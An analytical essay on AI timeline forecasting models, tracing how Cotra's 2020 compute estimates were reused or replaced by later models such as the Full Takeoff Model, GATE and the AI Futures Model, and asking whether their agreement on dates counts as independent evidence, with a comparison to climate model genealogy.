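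Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The group converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress due to AI, which requires a much larger increase in individual researchers' productivity. Even in Kokotajlo's August simulations, such a speed-up by November had less than a 4% chance.

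The forecasters then tried several ways of estimating when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour speed-up that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how far it has automated its research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
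| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method is the only one that uses the full model, and it gives the earliest date. But it relies on simulations that the authors had considered very unlikely in August. In the median surviving run, AI's research taste already matched a typical human researcher's in September 2026. The dates became later when the runs also had to match a smaller, 1.2-fold speed-up in May. The authors looked for the assumption that had failed but couldn't reach a firm conclusion, so it's hard to know how far to trust the filtered model.

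The new evidence also comes from one company, and outsiders can't check most of it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important data as proprietary. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. METR had measured progress by scores on well-specified tests. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says the case for a lasting acceleration is weaker without Anthropic's unreleased models, because the public models could also fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress.

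Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks such tests are the wrong evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can complete in real research are much shorter than the benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied, and the gap was widening. Redwood Research also found shorter horizons on real work but saw no sign that the gap was growing quickly.

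If the gap is constant, it delays the automated coder by a fixed number of doublings. A threefold gap is about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at the recent pace. If the gap keeps widening, extrapolating from benchmarks will give dates that are too early, and the error will be larger for more distant milestones. Naam's data covers only a few months and excludes Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, so each finding could be true of the companies it covers. Zvi also expects a large acceleration but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks the METR report should have surprised people less, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described the same trend.

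## What each model kept, replaced and changed

Some of Cotra's 2020 inputs stayed in use much longer than others. GATE still uses her training requirement as its default. The AI Futures Model, released only nine months later, appears to use none of her numbers, so age alone doesn't explain why they were dropped.

The table below uses four labels. "Same value" means the modeller reused a number, sometimes with an adjustment. "Same method" means the modeller repeated an estimate with new data, "same structure" means the modeller kept only the form of the calculation, and "independent" means the modeller argued for the input separately. Each cell compares the model with Cotra's 2020 report unless the cell names the Full Takeoff Model (FTM).

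| Model | Requirement (FLOP) | Hardware price-performance | Spending | Algorithmic progress | Automation feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, 2020 | Median near 10^35, 2020 algorithms | Doubles every 2.5 years | $1 billion in 2025, doubling every 2 years up to 1% of US GDP | Requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years | None |
| Semi-informative priors, computation version, 2021 | Independent, but with the same value for evolution (10^41) | Same value: hundredfold gain by 2036 | Same value in one case ($100 billion in 2036), independent in the other ($100 million) | Not projected | None |
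| Biological anchors with tournament inputs, 2023 | Same value | Same structure: doubles every 4.1 years | Same structure: $35 million in 2024, doubling every 8.4 years | Same structure: halves every 1.6 years | None |
| Direct Approach, 2023 | Independent: about 10^32, 2023 algorithms | Same method, new data: 4×10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2023 | Same method, new data: about threefold a year | Same method, new data: 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, slowed by a third | None |
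| Full Takeoff Model, 2023 | Same value, raised tenfold to 10^36 | Same structure: 5.2 doublings per doubling of research | Same value up to 2030 ($4 billion), new growth rates later | Same value (2.5-year doubling) inside a new equation | Independent: AI does research and raises output |
| FTM rerun by Crox, 2025 | Independent: 2×10^32, using the FTM's gap | FTM's method, new data: 1.35- to 1.6-fold a year | FTM's method, new data: 2.5-fold a year | FTM's method, new data: threefold a year | Same as the FTM |
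| GATE, 2025 | Same value by citation: 10^36.5, 2025 algorithms | FTM's structure and return of 5.2, starting at 27.5% a year | Independent: a planner chooses it | FTM's structure, new data: starts at 70% a year | Independent and weaker: AI makes the economy richer, which pays for research |
| AI Futures Model, 2025 | Independent: extends METR's time horizons | Independent: part of a projection of the leading company's computation | Part of the same projection | FTM's structure: each doubling takes about 24% more effort | FTM's structure, for software only |

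### The requirement

Later modellers discarded Cotra's requirement completely more often than any other input. The Direct Approach, Crox and the AI Futures Project each replaced it with an estimate based on existing AI systems. Among the models that kept it, though, it was roughly the input that lasted longest with the least revision. Hadshar used it unchanged, Davidson raised it tenfold, and the default in *GATE*, which came nearly two years after the Direct Approach, is about 30 times Cotra's median.

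The figures in that column assume algorithms from different years. The Direct Approach's 10^32 FLOP assumes 2023 algorithms, and Crox counted algorithmic progress from 2022. If algorithms improved threefold a year, both requirements come to between 2×10^33 and 3×10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about one and a half orders of magnitude below Cotra's median. Without this conversion, the difference appears to be nearly three orders of magnitude.

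The 2020 estimate of the compute needed to train transformative AI probably lasted because forecasters had no new data to replace it with. They learn about prices and spending from every new chip or large training run, but nobody can observe the compute requirement until someone trains the system. The estimate's long use is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

The idea of using the brain to estimate how much computation AI needs is much older than Cotra's report. An appendix to *GATE* cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who calculated in 1976 that the brain's visual cortex was 1.6 million times as powerful as the computer vision systems of the day. At the pace of Moore's law, the gap would close in about 40 years, by 2016, a prediction Epoch AI calls remarkably accurate. This gives some support to using computation to forecast AI. However, Moravec compared the computing power needed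 to run a vision system, while Cotra estimated the total computation needed to train a model, and her largest uncertainty, the horizon length, has no counterpart in his estimate.

An inherited requirement also affects other inputs. Davidson built correlations between inputs into his 10,000 simulations, so a low requirement tends to come with a narrow effective FLOP gap and faster growth in investment. Epoch AI expresses GATE's gap as a share of the distance from the largest existing run to the requirement. It set the share at 55% by assuming that automation picks up at 10^30.5 FLOP, after about ten more years of growth in training runs. If a user lowers the requirement to 10^34.5 FLOP but leaves the share alone, the compute at which automation picks up also falls by almost an order of magnitude, even though the ten-year argument for 10^30.5 hasn't changed.

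### Spending

Cotra drew the path of spending by hand, while later models seem to calculate it. In the Full Takeoff Model, training budgets respond to economic growth, but the rest of the spending path is still assumed. Davidson lists as a limitation that the model doesn't represent anyone's incentive to invest and relies on "hacky assumptions" about investment before and after the world wakes up to AI. GATE represents that incentive through its planner.

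This pattern holds only for the line of models from Cotra through Davidson to GATE. Crox went back to measured growth rates the same year GATE appeared, and the AI Futures Project later stopped projecting any dollar amounts.

GATE calculates the path, so judgement enters through the choice of parameters instead. Two of them determine how fast the model's planner can buy chips. Epoch AI set the first, a timescale of two years, using a sample of 635 chip factory projects. The average time from construction to production in that sample was between 1.6 and 2.2 years, depending on the region. The second sets how steeply costs rise when the planner buys faster, and *GATE* supports its value only with the argument that chips must be harder to scale up than ordinary capital. The value for the planner's patience comes from economic studies of how people save and how governments value the future.

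These parameters have more research behind them than a guess about what AI companies will do in 2040. But that research covers factories built in normal times and households with ordinary prospects, and the planner uses it to choose a hundredfold jump in AI investment. If the resulting investment path looks absurd, a user can't easily tell which parameter caused it. Cotra's spending path was cruder, but anyone could compare it with the cost of the latest training run.

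Cotra's spending ceiling of 1% of GDP stayed in use longer than her projected spending path. Davidson applied the ceiling to world output instead of US output, and also capped worldwide spending on hardware research at 1% of world output. The Direct Approach's range for the ceiling includes 1%. GATE's planner spends twenty times that share in its first year.

### Hardware and algorithms

Epoch AI's data replaced Cotra's sources for both trends, but only the algorithmic rate changed much. Cotra had already based the hardware rate mainly on past chip prices. Davidson's default, based on Epoch AI's prices for graphics chips, gives the same doubling time of 2.5 years, as does GATE's starting rate of 27.5% a year.

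Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2 to 3.5 years. GATE uses a doubling time of one year, and Crox's rerun uses one of under eight months. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model stays within Cotra's range, at 2.5 years. Davidson noted that most measurements in specific fields showed software doubling every one to two years, but he followed Cotra in assuming slower progress for AGI.

Elsewhere in the same summary, he argues that superintelligence would probably follow AGI within a year, and supports this by writing that AI software is already doubling roughly once a year, a faster rate than the one he used to date AGI. The two rates are consistent only if progress on AGI is slower than progress on existing systems.

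*GATE* still bases its rate partly on the evidence Cotra used. It cites three halving times: the 16 months from the ImageNet study that Cotra relied on, about 9 months from a computer vision study by Erdil and Besiroglu, and the 8 months from the language model study by Ho and colleagues.

Epoch AI concludes that the compute requirement halves roughly once a year, which matches the model's starting rate. The simple average of the three halving times is 11 months, or 8.5 months without the ImageNet study. That study, Cotra's main source, still seems to slow the estimated rate slightly, but it no longer determines it.

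One shared source has therefore largely replaced another, and the new one covers more of each model. Four of GATE's six core contributors (Erdil, Besiroglu, Ho and Sevilla) also co-wrote the language model study. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho wrote the two papers behind GATE's return to software research and its hardware ceiling. The size of the largest training run comes from Epoch AI's own data, since few other organisations collect such measurements. GATE depends on a single organisation for most of its inputs other than the requirement and the general economic parameters, whereas Cotra relied on a single paper for one of her four inputs.

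### Automation feedback

Feedback is the only column with no counterpart in the 2020 projections. Davidson took it from economic models of automation. Crox kept his version, GATE replaced it with a much weaker effect, and the AI Futures Project dropped the half that concerns chips.

Even in the Full Takeoff Model, the inherited growth rates matter for longer than one might expect. Davidson reports median doubling times at several points before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks.

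| Time before full automation | FLOP per dollar doubles every | Software efficiency doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 5 years | 2.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 2 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 year | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |

Both rates stay close to the ones Cotra assumed until about five years before the end. If those rates are too slow, as the one for algorithms was, most of the resulting delay comes before the feedback has much effect.

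### The people who built the models

Many of the same people worked on these models or commented on them.

- Davidson wrote both the semi-informative priors forecast and the Full Takeoff Model. He credits Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI since well before these models, with introducing many of the core ideas of the second.
- Jaime Sevilla and Eduardo Infante Roldán of Epoch AI helped code the Full Takeoff Model. Sevilla was later a core contributor to GATE, and Roldán led its engineering.
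- Erdil and Besiroglu gave Davidson feedback before they worked on GATE.
- Kokotajlo and Lifland gave Davidson feedback and later worked on the AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo commented on GATE as well.
- Cotra gave feedback on the Full Takeoff Model and on Epoch AI's guide to her own report. She later joined METR, whose time horizons the AI Futures Project uses to set its requirement.

Nearly everyone who built a later model, including those who made new estimates, knew the earlier numbers and often knew the people who had chosen them. When two models share an assumption, the modellers may have picked it up in conversation just as easily as from a paper they cited.

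The overlap doesn't show that anyone deferred to anyone else. Davidson also thanks Yudkowsky, who rejects estimating the requirement from biology at all, and Kokotajlo read Davidson's work and proposed a requirement about three million times lower. An acknowledgement shows that someone commented on a draft, but not what they objected to or whether the author changed anything. The overlap also doesn't make a shared number wrong, since a reviewer who knows the earlier models is well placed to notice a mistake.

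In 2023 Barnett and Besiroglu criticised Cotra's requirement as too broad and developed the Direct Approach as an alternative. Yet two years later both were core contributors to GATE, which uses Cotra's requirement, and Barnett worked on its parameter settings. They may have thought a familiar default would suit economists better, or their colleagues may have preferred it.

### How caveats get lost

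When modellers use someone else's estimate for a parameter in a simulation, they usually cite it but often leave out its reservations, so it looks like an established result to the next reader. Cotra set the weights behind her requirement by judgement, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that the resulting distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. She also included the base year in its name, which Hadshar gives as the "2020 training computation requirements distribution".

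*GATE* cites Cotra's distribution for its default of 10^36.5 effective FLOP and permits a range of only eight orders of magnitude. Epoch AI counts effective FLOP from 2025 and does not convert from Cotra's 2020 baseline. At *GATE*'s own rate of algorithmic progress, the default therefore equals about 10^38 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about a thousand times the median of Cotra's distribution.

Smaller changes also appear in texts that don't build a model. Epoch AI's guide gives the short-horizon anchor a weight of 15% and the long-horizon anchor 20%, the reverse of Cotra's weights. By the guide's own figures for the two anchors, this moves 5% of the probability to a compute requirement about five orders of magnitude higher. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the evolution anchor at 10^45 FLOP instead of 10^41. Davidson's summary says in its main text that his model uses the same distribution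 as Cotra's, and gives the tenfold increase in a footnote.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Cotra's warning that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to slow the measured rate of algorithmic progress. She expected many readers to change her assumption and thought some would assume progress even faster than measured. The warning was easy to find but had little effect at first. Davidson kept roughly her rate in 2023, and Crox used a much faster one in his model in 2025.

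## Whether agreement among the models is independent confirmation

Three recent models seem to agree. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, rerun with measured growth rates, gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034, and the AI Futures Model gave about 2030 to 2032 when it came out in December 2025. Their agreement looks like better evidence than one model's forecast, but how much better depends on whether they forecast the same event and how likely they are to be wrong together.

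### Three dates for three events

| Model | Event | Date | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, rerun by Crox | AI can do all the cognitive tasks people were paid for in 2020 | Late 2028 or 2030 | A single run, or the average of three scenarios |
| GATE | AI can do essentially all tasks, including physical ones | 2034 | A single run with median parameters |
| AI Futures Model | AI can replace an AI company's programmers | Late 2029 to mid-2032 | Medians of many simulations, the latest one adjusted by judgement |

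Taken literally, the Crox and AI Futures forecasts contradict each other. Crox expects all cognitive work to be automated by 2028 or 2030, mostly before the AI Futures forecasters expect AI to take over just coding. But an AI that can do every cognitive task can also write a company's code, so coding should be automated first.

Converting the forecasts to the same event makes the gap clearer. Lifland's takeoff probabilities imply a median delay of a little over two years between the automated coder and superintelligence. His date for the coder is mid-2032, which puts superintelligence around late 2034. AI that merely matches people at all cognitive work should arrive somewhat earlier, perhaps in 2033 or 2034. That is three to six years later than Crox's dates.

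The dates are also different kinds of estimates. In Davidson's original model, the single best-guess run gave a date three years earlier than the median of many runs.

The closest match is between GATE and a rarely quoted version of Crox's rerun. When he changed only the growth rates and kept Davidson's requirement of 10^36 FLOP, full automation came in late 2034. GATE gives 2034 with a requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP, which Epoch AI also took from Cotra. The match is partly a coincidence, because the two models reach that date in very different ways. GATE's planner puts 20% of world output into AI in the first year, while Crox continues the growth measured up to 2024.

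The agreement has also weakened since 2025. By August 2026, the AI Futures forecasters' median dates for the automated coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

### How one error moves every date

When forecasters make separate mistakes, some of their dates will be too early and others too late, so an average is usually closer to the truth than a typical forecast, but averaging doesn't remove a mistake they all share.

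In the arrival-date formula, a shared mistake can shift the result by about ten years. The largest training run of 2020 used about 10^23.5 FLOP, which is 12.5 orders of magnitude below a requirement of 10^36. At the 3.6-fold yearly growth that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives as the expected rate, closing that gap takes about 22 years. At the measured rate of 10.7-fold, it takes about 12.

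Now suppose that three forecasters disagree about the requirement but use the same starting point and growth rate.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Date at 3.6-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10^35 | 2041 | 2031 |
| 10^36 | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10^37 | 2044 | 2033 |

With the slower growth rate, the three models' dates fall within about four years of each other, although their estimates of the requirement differ by a factor of a hundred. The spread in dates reflects only that difference, and it would be just as narrow if the growth rate were far off. If the faster rate is right, all three dates are about ten years too late. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the true date is probably within a few years of the early 2040s.

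Davidson's best-guess run in 2023 projected full automation in 2040, and Cotra had recently moved her own median for transformative AI to 2040. These dates were not independent confirmation of each other, because Davidson had used roughly Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, which was much too slow.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* adds that several smaller errors in the forecasts pointed, by chance, in the same direction as the error in algorithmic progress. A later modeller who copies the whole set of inputs also copies these errors.

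### Counting effective forecasts

Statisticians have a simple way to express the loss. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as some smaller number of independent ones. The psychologists Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give their result for the case in which every pair of sources is equally correlated:

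```
effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)
```

Here n is the number of forecasts and r is the correlation of their errors. If each forecast has an error variance of s², the average of n forecasts has a variance of

```
(s² / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)
```

With m independent forecasts it would be s² / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

One way to think about r is to split each forecaster's error into a part that everyone shares and a part that is their own. If the two parts are unrelated, r is the fraction of the total variance that comes from the shared part. When half the variance comes from shared inputs, r is 0.5.

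| Correlation of errors | 3 forecasts count as | 6 forecasts count as | Unlimited forecasts count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The last column, 1/r, is the upper bound on the number of independent forecasts the models can be equivalent to, however many are built. At a correlation of 0.8, AI timeline models in this tradition can never be equivalent to more than 1.25 independent forecasts. Clemen and Winkler call such upper bounds "remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) describes the same result in terms of adding one more correlated expert, who usually contributes very little.

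If each forecast had a standard error of six years, averaging three independent forecasts would reduce it to about three and a half years. If the errors of each pair of forecasts had a correlation of 0.5, the average would still have a standard error of nearly five years, and at a correlation of 0.8 it would be about five and a half.

The formula assumes that all the forecasts are of the same quantity, which isn't true of the three models here. It also assumes that the errors are jointly normal, equally large and centred on zero, and that every pair has the same correlation. The last assumption is the easiest to relax, because for a simple average of the forecasts, r can be the average correlation over all pairs. If Crox's rerun and GATE had a correlation of 0.8, and each had a correlation of 0.2 with the AI Futures Model, the average would be 0.4 and the three would count as about 1.7 independent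 forecasts.

Those numbers are invented, because nobody has measured r for AI timeline models. Measuring it directly would require a record of past errors, which doesn't exist for an event that hasn't happened. Broomell and Budescu report correlations between experts in other fields of 0.82 to 0.96 for economic modelling, 0.84 to 0.97 for sports forecasting and 0.76 to 0.79 for medicine. These shouldn't be put straight into the formula, because forecasts can be highly correlated even if their errors aren't. Two good sports forecasters, for example, will agree a lot because they both know which teams are strong. The figures do show that experts who have similar training and see the same data tend to give similar answers.

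### The same problem in climate science

Climate scientists have argued for longer about whether agreement among models is independent confirmation. They often treat a result as more reliable when many general circulation models, which simulate the atmosphere, the oceans and other parts of the climate, agree on it. Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010), in *What does it mean when climate models agree?*, found this reasoning in 118 articles from six leading journals.

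The reasoning goes back to the biologist Richard Levins. Every model contains simplifications its author knows to be false, and Levins argued in 1966 that if several models make different simplifications and still reach the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any of them. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. Pirtle and colleagues point out that this works only if the simplifications are independent, and in climate science they often aren't. New groups commonly started from another group's model, because writing one from scratch was slow and expensive. Among the 23 models used for a major international assessment in 2007, some were older and newer versions of the same model, and others differed mainly in resolution.

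The shared ancestry of climate models is visible in their results. In *Climate model genealogy* (2011), Masson and Knutti grouped models by the patterns of temperature or rainfall they simulated, and found strong similarities between models from the same institution, models that shared an atmospheric component, and successive versions of one model. In a 2013 follow-up, Knutti, Masson and Gettelman found that the next generation of models fitted observations better, but most were still closely tied to their predecessors.

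Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, tried to count how many separate models there were in a set of 24. They compared the models' simulations of the twentieth century with observations and found the effective number to be much smaller than 24. Models from the same research centre explained only part of the reduction, because there were similarities across the whole set.

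In *When Climate Models Agree*, the philosopher Wendy Parker concluded that agreement among the climate models of the time didn't by itself give good reason to think a prediction was true, justify significantly more confidence in it, or make a claim to have evidence for it more secure.

None of this makes global warming doubtful. Scientists also have temperature records and reconstructions of past climates, and the models share some physics, such as the conservation of energy, that nobody has reason to question. AI forecasters, by contrast, have no earlier transition to AGI to test a model against, and some of what their models share is guesswork.

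### Six tests of independence

Pirtle and colleagues list six respects in which climate models can be more or less independent. All six have counterparts in AI forecasting.

| Respect | Crox's rerun and GATE | AI Futures Model, compared with those two |
|---|---|---|
| Basic assumptions | Shared: enough effective compute automates every task | Mostly shared, with one company's research in place of the whole economy |
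| Parameters | Partly shared, including the source for the return to hardware research | Mostly different |
| Scope and simplifications | Different: GATE has a planner, and money drives its research | Different: no chip research and no wider economy |
| Data | Mostly Epoch AI's | Mostly METR's |
| Code | Different methods of calculation, some of the same programmers | A separate simulation |
| History and people | Strong overlap | Some overlap, mainly through feedback on drafts |

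Crox's rerun and GATE have little independence in their data or the people behind them, so the agreement between them deserves little weight. The AI Futures Model is much more independent, with its own parameters and a different main source of data. A similar date from it is therefore more informative, at least when the dates are for the same event.

Pirtle and colleagues also propose a minimum condition: agreement can be informative only if the models could have disagreed. These three could easily have disagreed about the date, but had much less room to disagree about whether effective compute is the right thing to measure. In all three, a large enough increase in effective compute always produces the forecast event, apart from a small allowance in Davidson's model and an optional setting in GATE. If effective compute turned out to be a poor guide to what AI can do, the models would all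 fail, and their dates would give no advance warning.

Comparing only the dates can also make independent models look like copies of each other. Some climate scientists measure the independence of two models by how much their outputs differ, but two models can reach the same right answer for different reasons. Pirtle and colleagues therefore want to look at the causal assumptions as well. GATE and Crox's growth-only run make different assumptions about spending, which in principle makes their shared date of 2034 stronger evidence, but GATE's spending path has already turned out to be wrong.

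Pirtle and colleagues quote two climate scientists, Tebaldi and Knutti, who observed that modellers tend to build on earlier versions and change a parameter only when there is an obvious need. They seldom look for other values that would fit the past equally well but give a different future. Cotra's requirement survived into GATE in much this way, so the range of dates across the timeline models probably understates the real uncertainty.

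### The case for giving the agreement some weight

The philosopher of science Dethier thinks critics of climate models have set too high a standard for when agreement counts as confirmation. He argues that models need to vary only to an "extremely minimal" degree, and that existing arguments don't show that climate models vary less than that.

A small calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose the initial probability of AGI before 2035 is 50%, and a typical model has a 60% chance of giving a date before 2035 if AGI will arrive by then and a 40% chance if it won't. One such model with an early date raises the probability to 60%. Three independent models with early dates raise it to 77%. If the three share all their errors, they always give the same answer and the probability stays at 60%. Real models are somewhere between these extremes, so the second and third still add some evidence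 unless they are complete copies of the first. Under the effective-number formula, three forecasts likewise count as more than one whenever r is below 1.

So dependence among the models makes their agreement weaker evidence, but it is still evidence. That is a reason not to dismiss the agreement entirely, but it doesn't help much in deciding how much more confident to be in a forecast. An increase in confidence from 60% to 62% is confirmation, but few people would change their plans because of it.

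Shared inputs can also be right. The hardware doubling time of about 2.5 years that Cotra, Davidson and the GATE team all used has held up well, and a forecaster who chose a different value just to be different would have made a worse model. But confidence in that rate comes from decades of chip prices, so three models that use it provide no more evidence about chips than one.

Sharing a measurement is usually safer than sharing a guess, because other people can check the measurement and the size of its error is known to some extent, but that error can still be large. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' 95% interval for algorithmic progress in language models runs from about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. If physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year, closing the gap of 12.5 orders of magnitude takes about 15 years at the bottom of that interval and 10 at the top. The date can therefore fall anywhere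 from 2030 to 2035 even when every forecaster uses a published measurement, and that range is wide enough to contain most of the dates that supposedly agree.

A better argument against dismissing the agreement is that models can inherit the same requirement and still give very different dates. With roughly the same requirement, Cotra's model gave 2053, Davidson's gave 2043 and Hadshar's rerun gave about 2090. GATE uses a higher requirement and gives 2034. These dates span more than half a century, which is hard to explain if the models agree only because they all copied the same brain estimate.

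Crox and the AI Futures Project also dropped that estimate, so neither of their dates would change if Cotra was wrong about the brain by five orders of magnitude. I think this is the best evidence that the recent agreement doesn't just come from reusing the 2020 report. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because each replacement includes a large guess, one about the gap to full automation and the other about the time horizon an automated coder needs.

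Modellers may also have adjusted their guesses until the dates looked reasonable. Scott Alexander notes approvingly in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the updated date of 2030 "matches the current vibes". If others check their models against the prevailing view in this way, the models will agree with that view, and therefore with each other, even if they share no inputs. At least one modeller doesn't seem to have done this. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that his intuition favoured earlier dates than his model gave, but that he had mostly deferred to the model.

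### Evidence from outside the lineage

Forecasts that don't use effective compute could provide more independent support. The simplest is the revenue extrapolation that the AI Futures Project uses as a cross-check. It assumes that revenue grows roughly fourfold each year, which brings it to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The calculation doesn't use a training requirement or an estimate of algorithmic progress.

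However, the revenue forecast depends on growth continuing through a 5,000-fold increase. If revenue triples each year, the date becomes 2033, and if it doubles each year, 2038. It also isn't clear how much revenue would correspond to AGI. Revenue and the compute projections also share some causes, because companies pay for chips partly out of revenue and partly with money from investors who expect revenue later. If customers stopped buying AI services, both kinds of forecast would probably turn out too early.

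METR has extrapolated its time horizons by calendar date, without converting anything into effective compute. This extrapolation is largely independent of GATE and Crox's rerun, but the AI Futures Model uses the same METR data, so counting that model and the extrapolation as separate evidence would count METR's tasks twice.

Surveys and prediction platforms give a much wider range of dates. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. In late 2025, a combination of forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Survey respondents often haven't thought much about the question, and platform forecasters can read the models before they make predictions.

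The forecasts that rely least on Cotra's numbers often predict the latest arrival dates. The two versions of Davidson's semi-informative priors that don't use computation gave a 4% and an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave transformative AI less than a 4% chance by 2070. Both sets of estimates are old and probably too low, but a list of models that agree on the early 2030s looks more impressive without them.

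### How to test the agreement

The most direct test is to change one shared input, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, in every model and see which dates move. In the simple version of Crox's calculation, cutting that rate from threefold to 1.5-fold a year delays full automation by about two years. The AI Futures Model's date should move less if the cut also applies to past progress, because the model's requirement depends on the assumed past rate. GATE calculates progress from spending, so the test would require changing its research equation.

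A fuller version of this test could put a number on r:

1. Convert the shared inputs to the same units and the same base year, and choose one event for all the models to forecast.
2. Draw a value for each shared input at random and use that value in every model. Draw the other inputs separately for each model.
3. Record the date from each model.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and calculate the correlation between the dates.

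The simulation would cover only errors in the inputs. If all the models are wrong to treat effective compute as the main driver of progress, their errors are more correlated than the simulation can show.

Testing that assumption requires a model that doesn't rely on it. Someone could, for example, record which paid tasks employers have handed over to AI and project the trend forward, without reference to training runs. Such a model might give 2032 or 2070, so a date in the early 2030s would be independent support for the others. It would be more convincing if the modellers fixed their method before calculating a date.

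Forecasters can also compare the models before AGI arrives, because models that predict similar dates for AGI often make different predictions about the years before it. GATE's predicted jump in investment has already failed this kind of test, and over the next few years forecasters can check the research speed-ups that the other two models predict.
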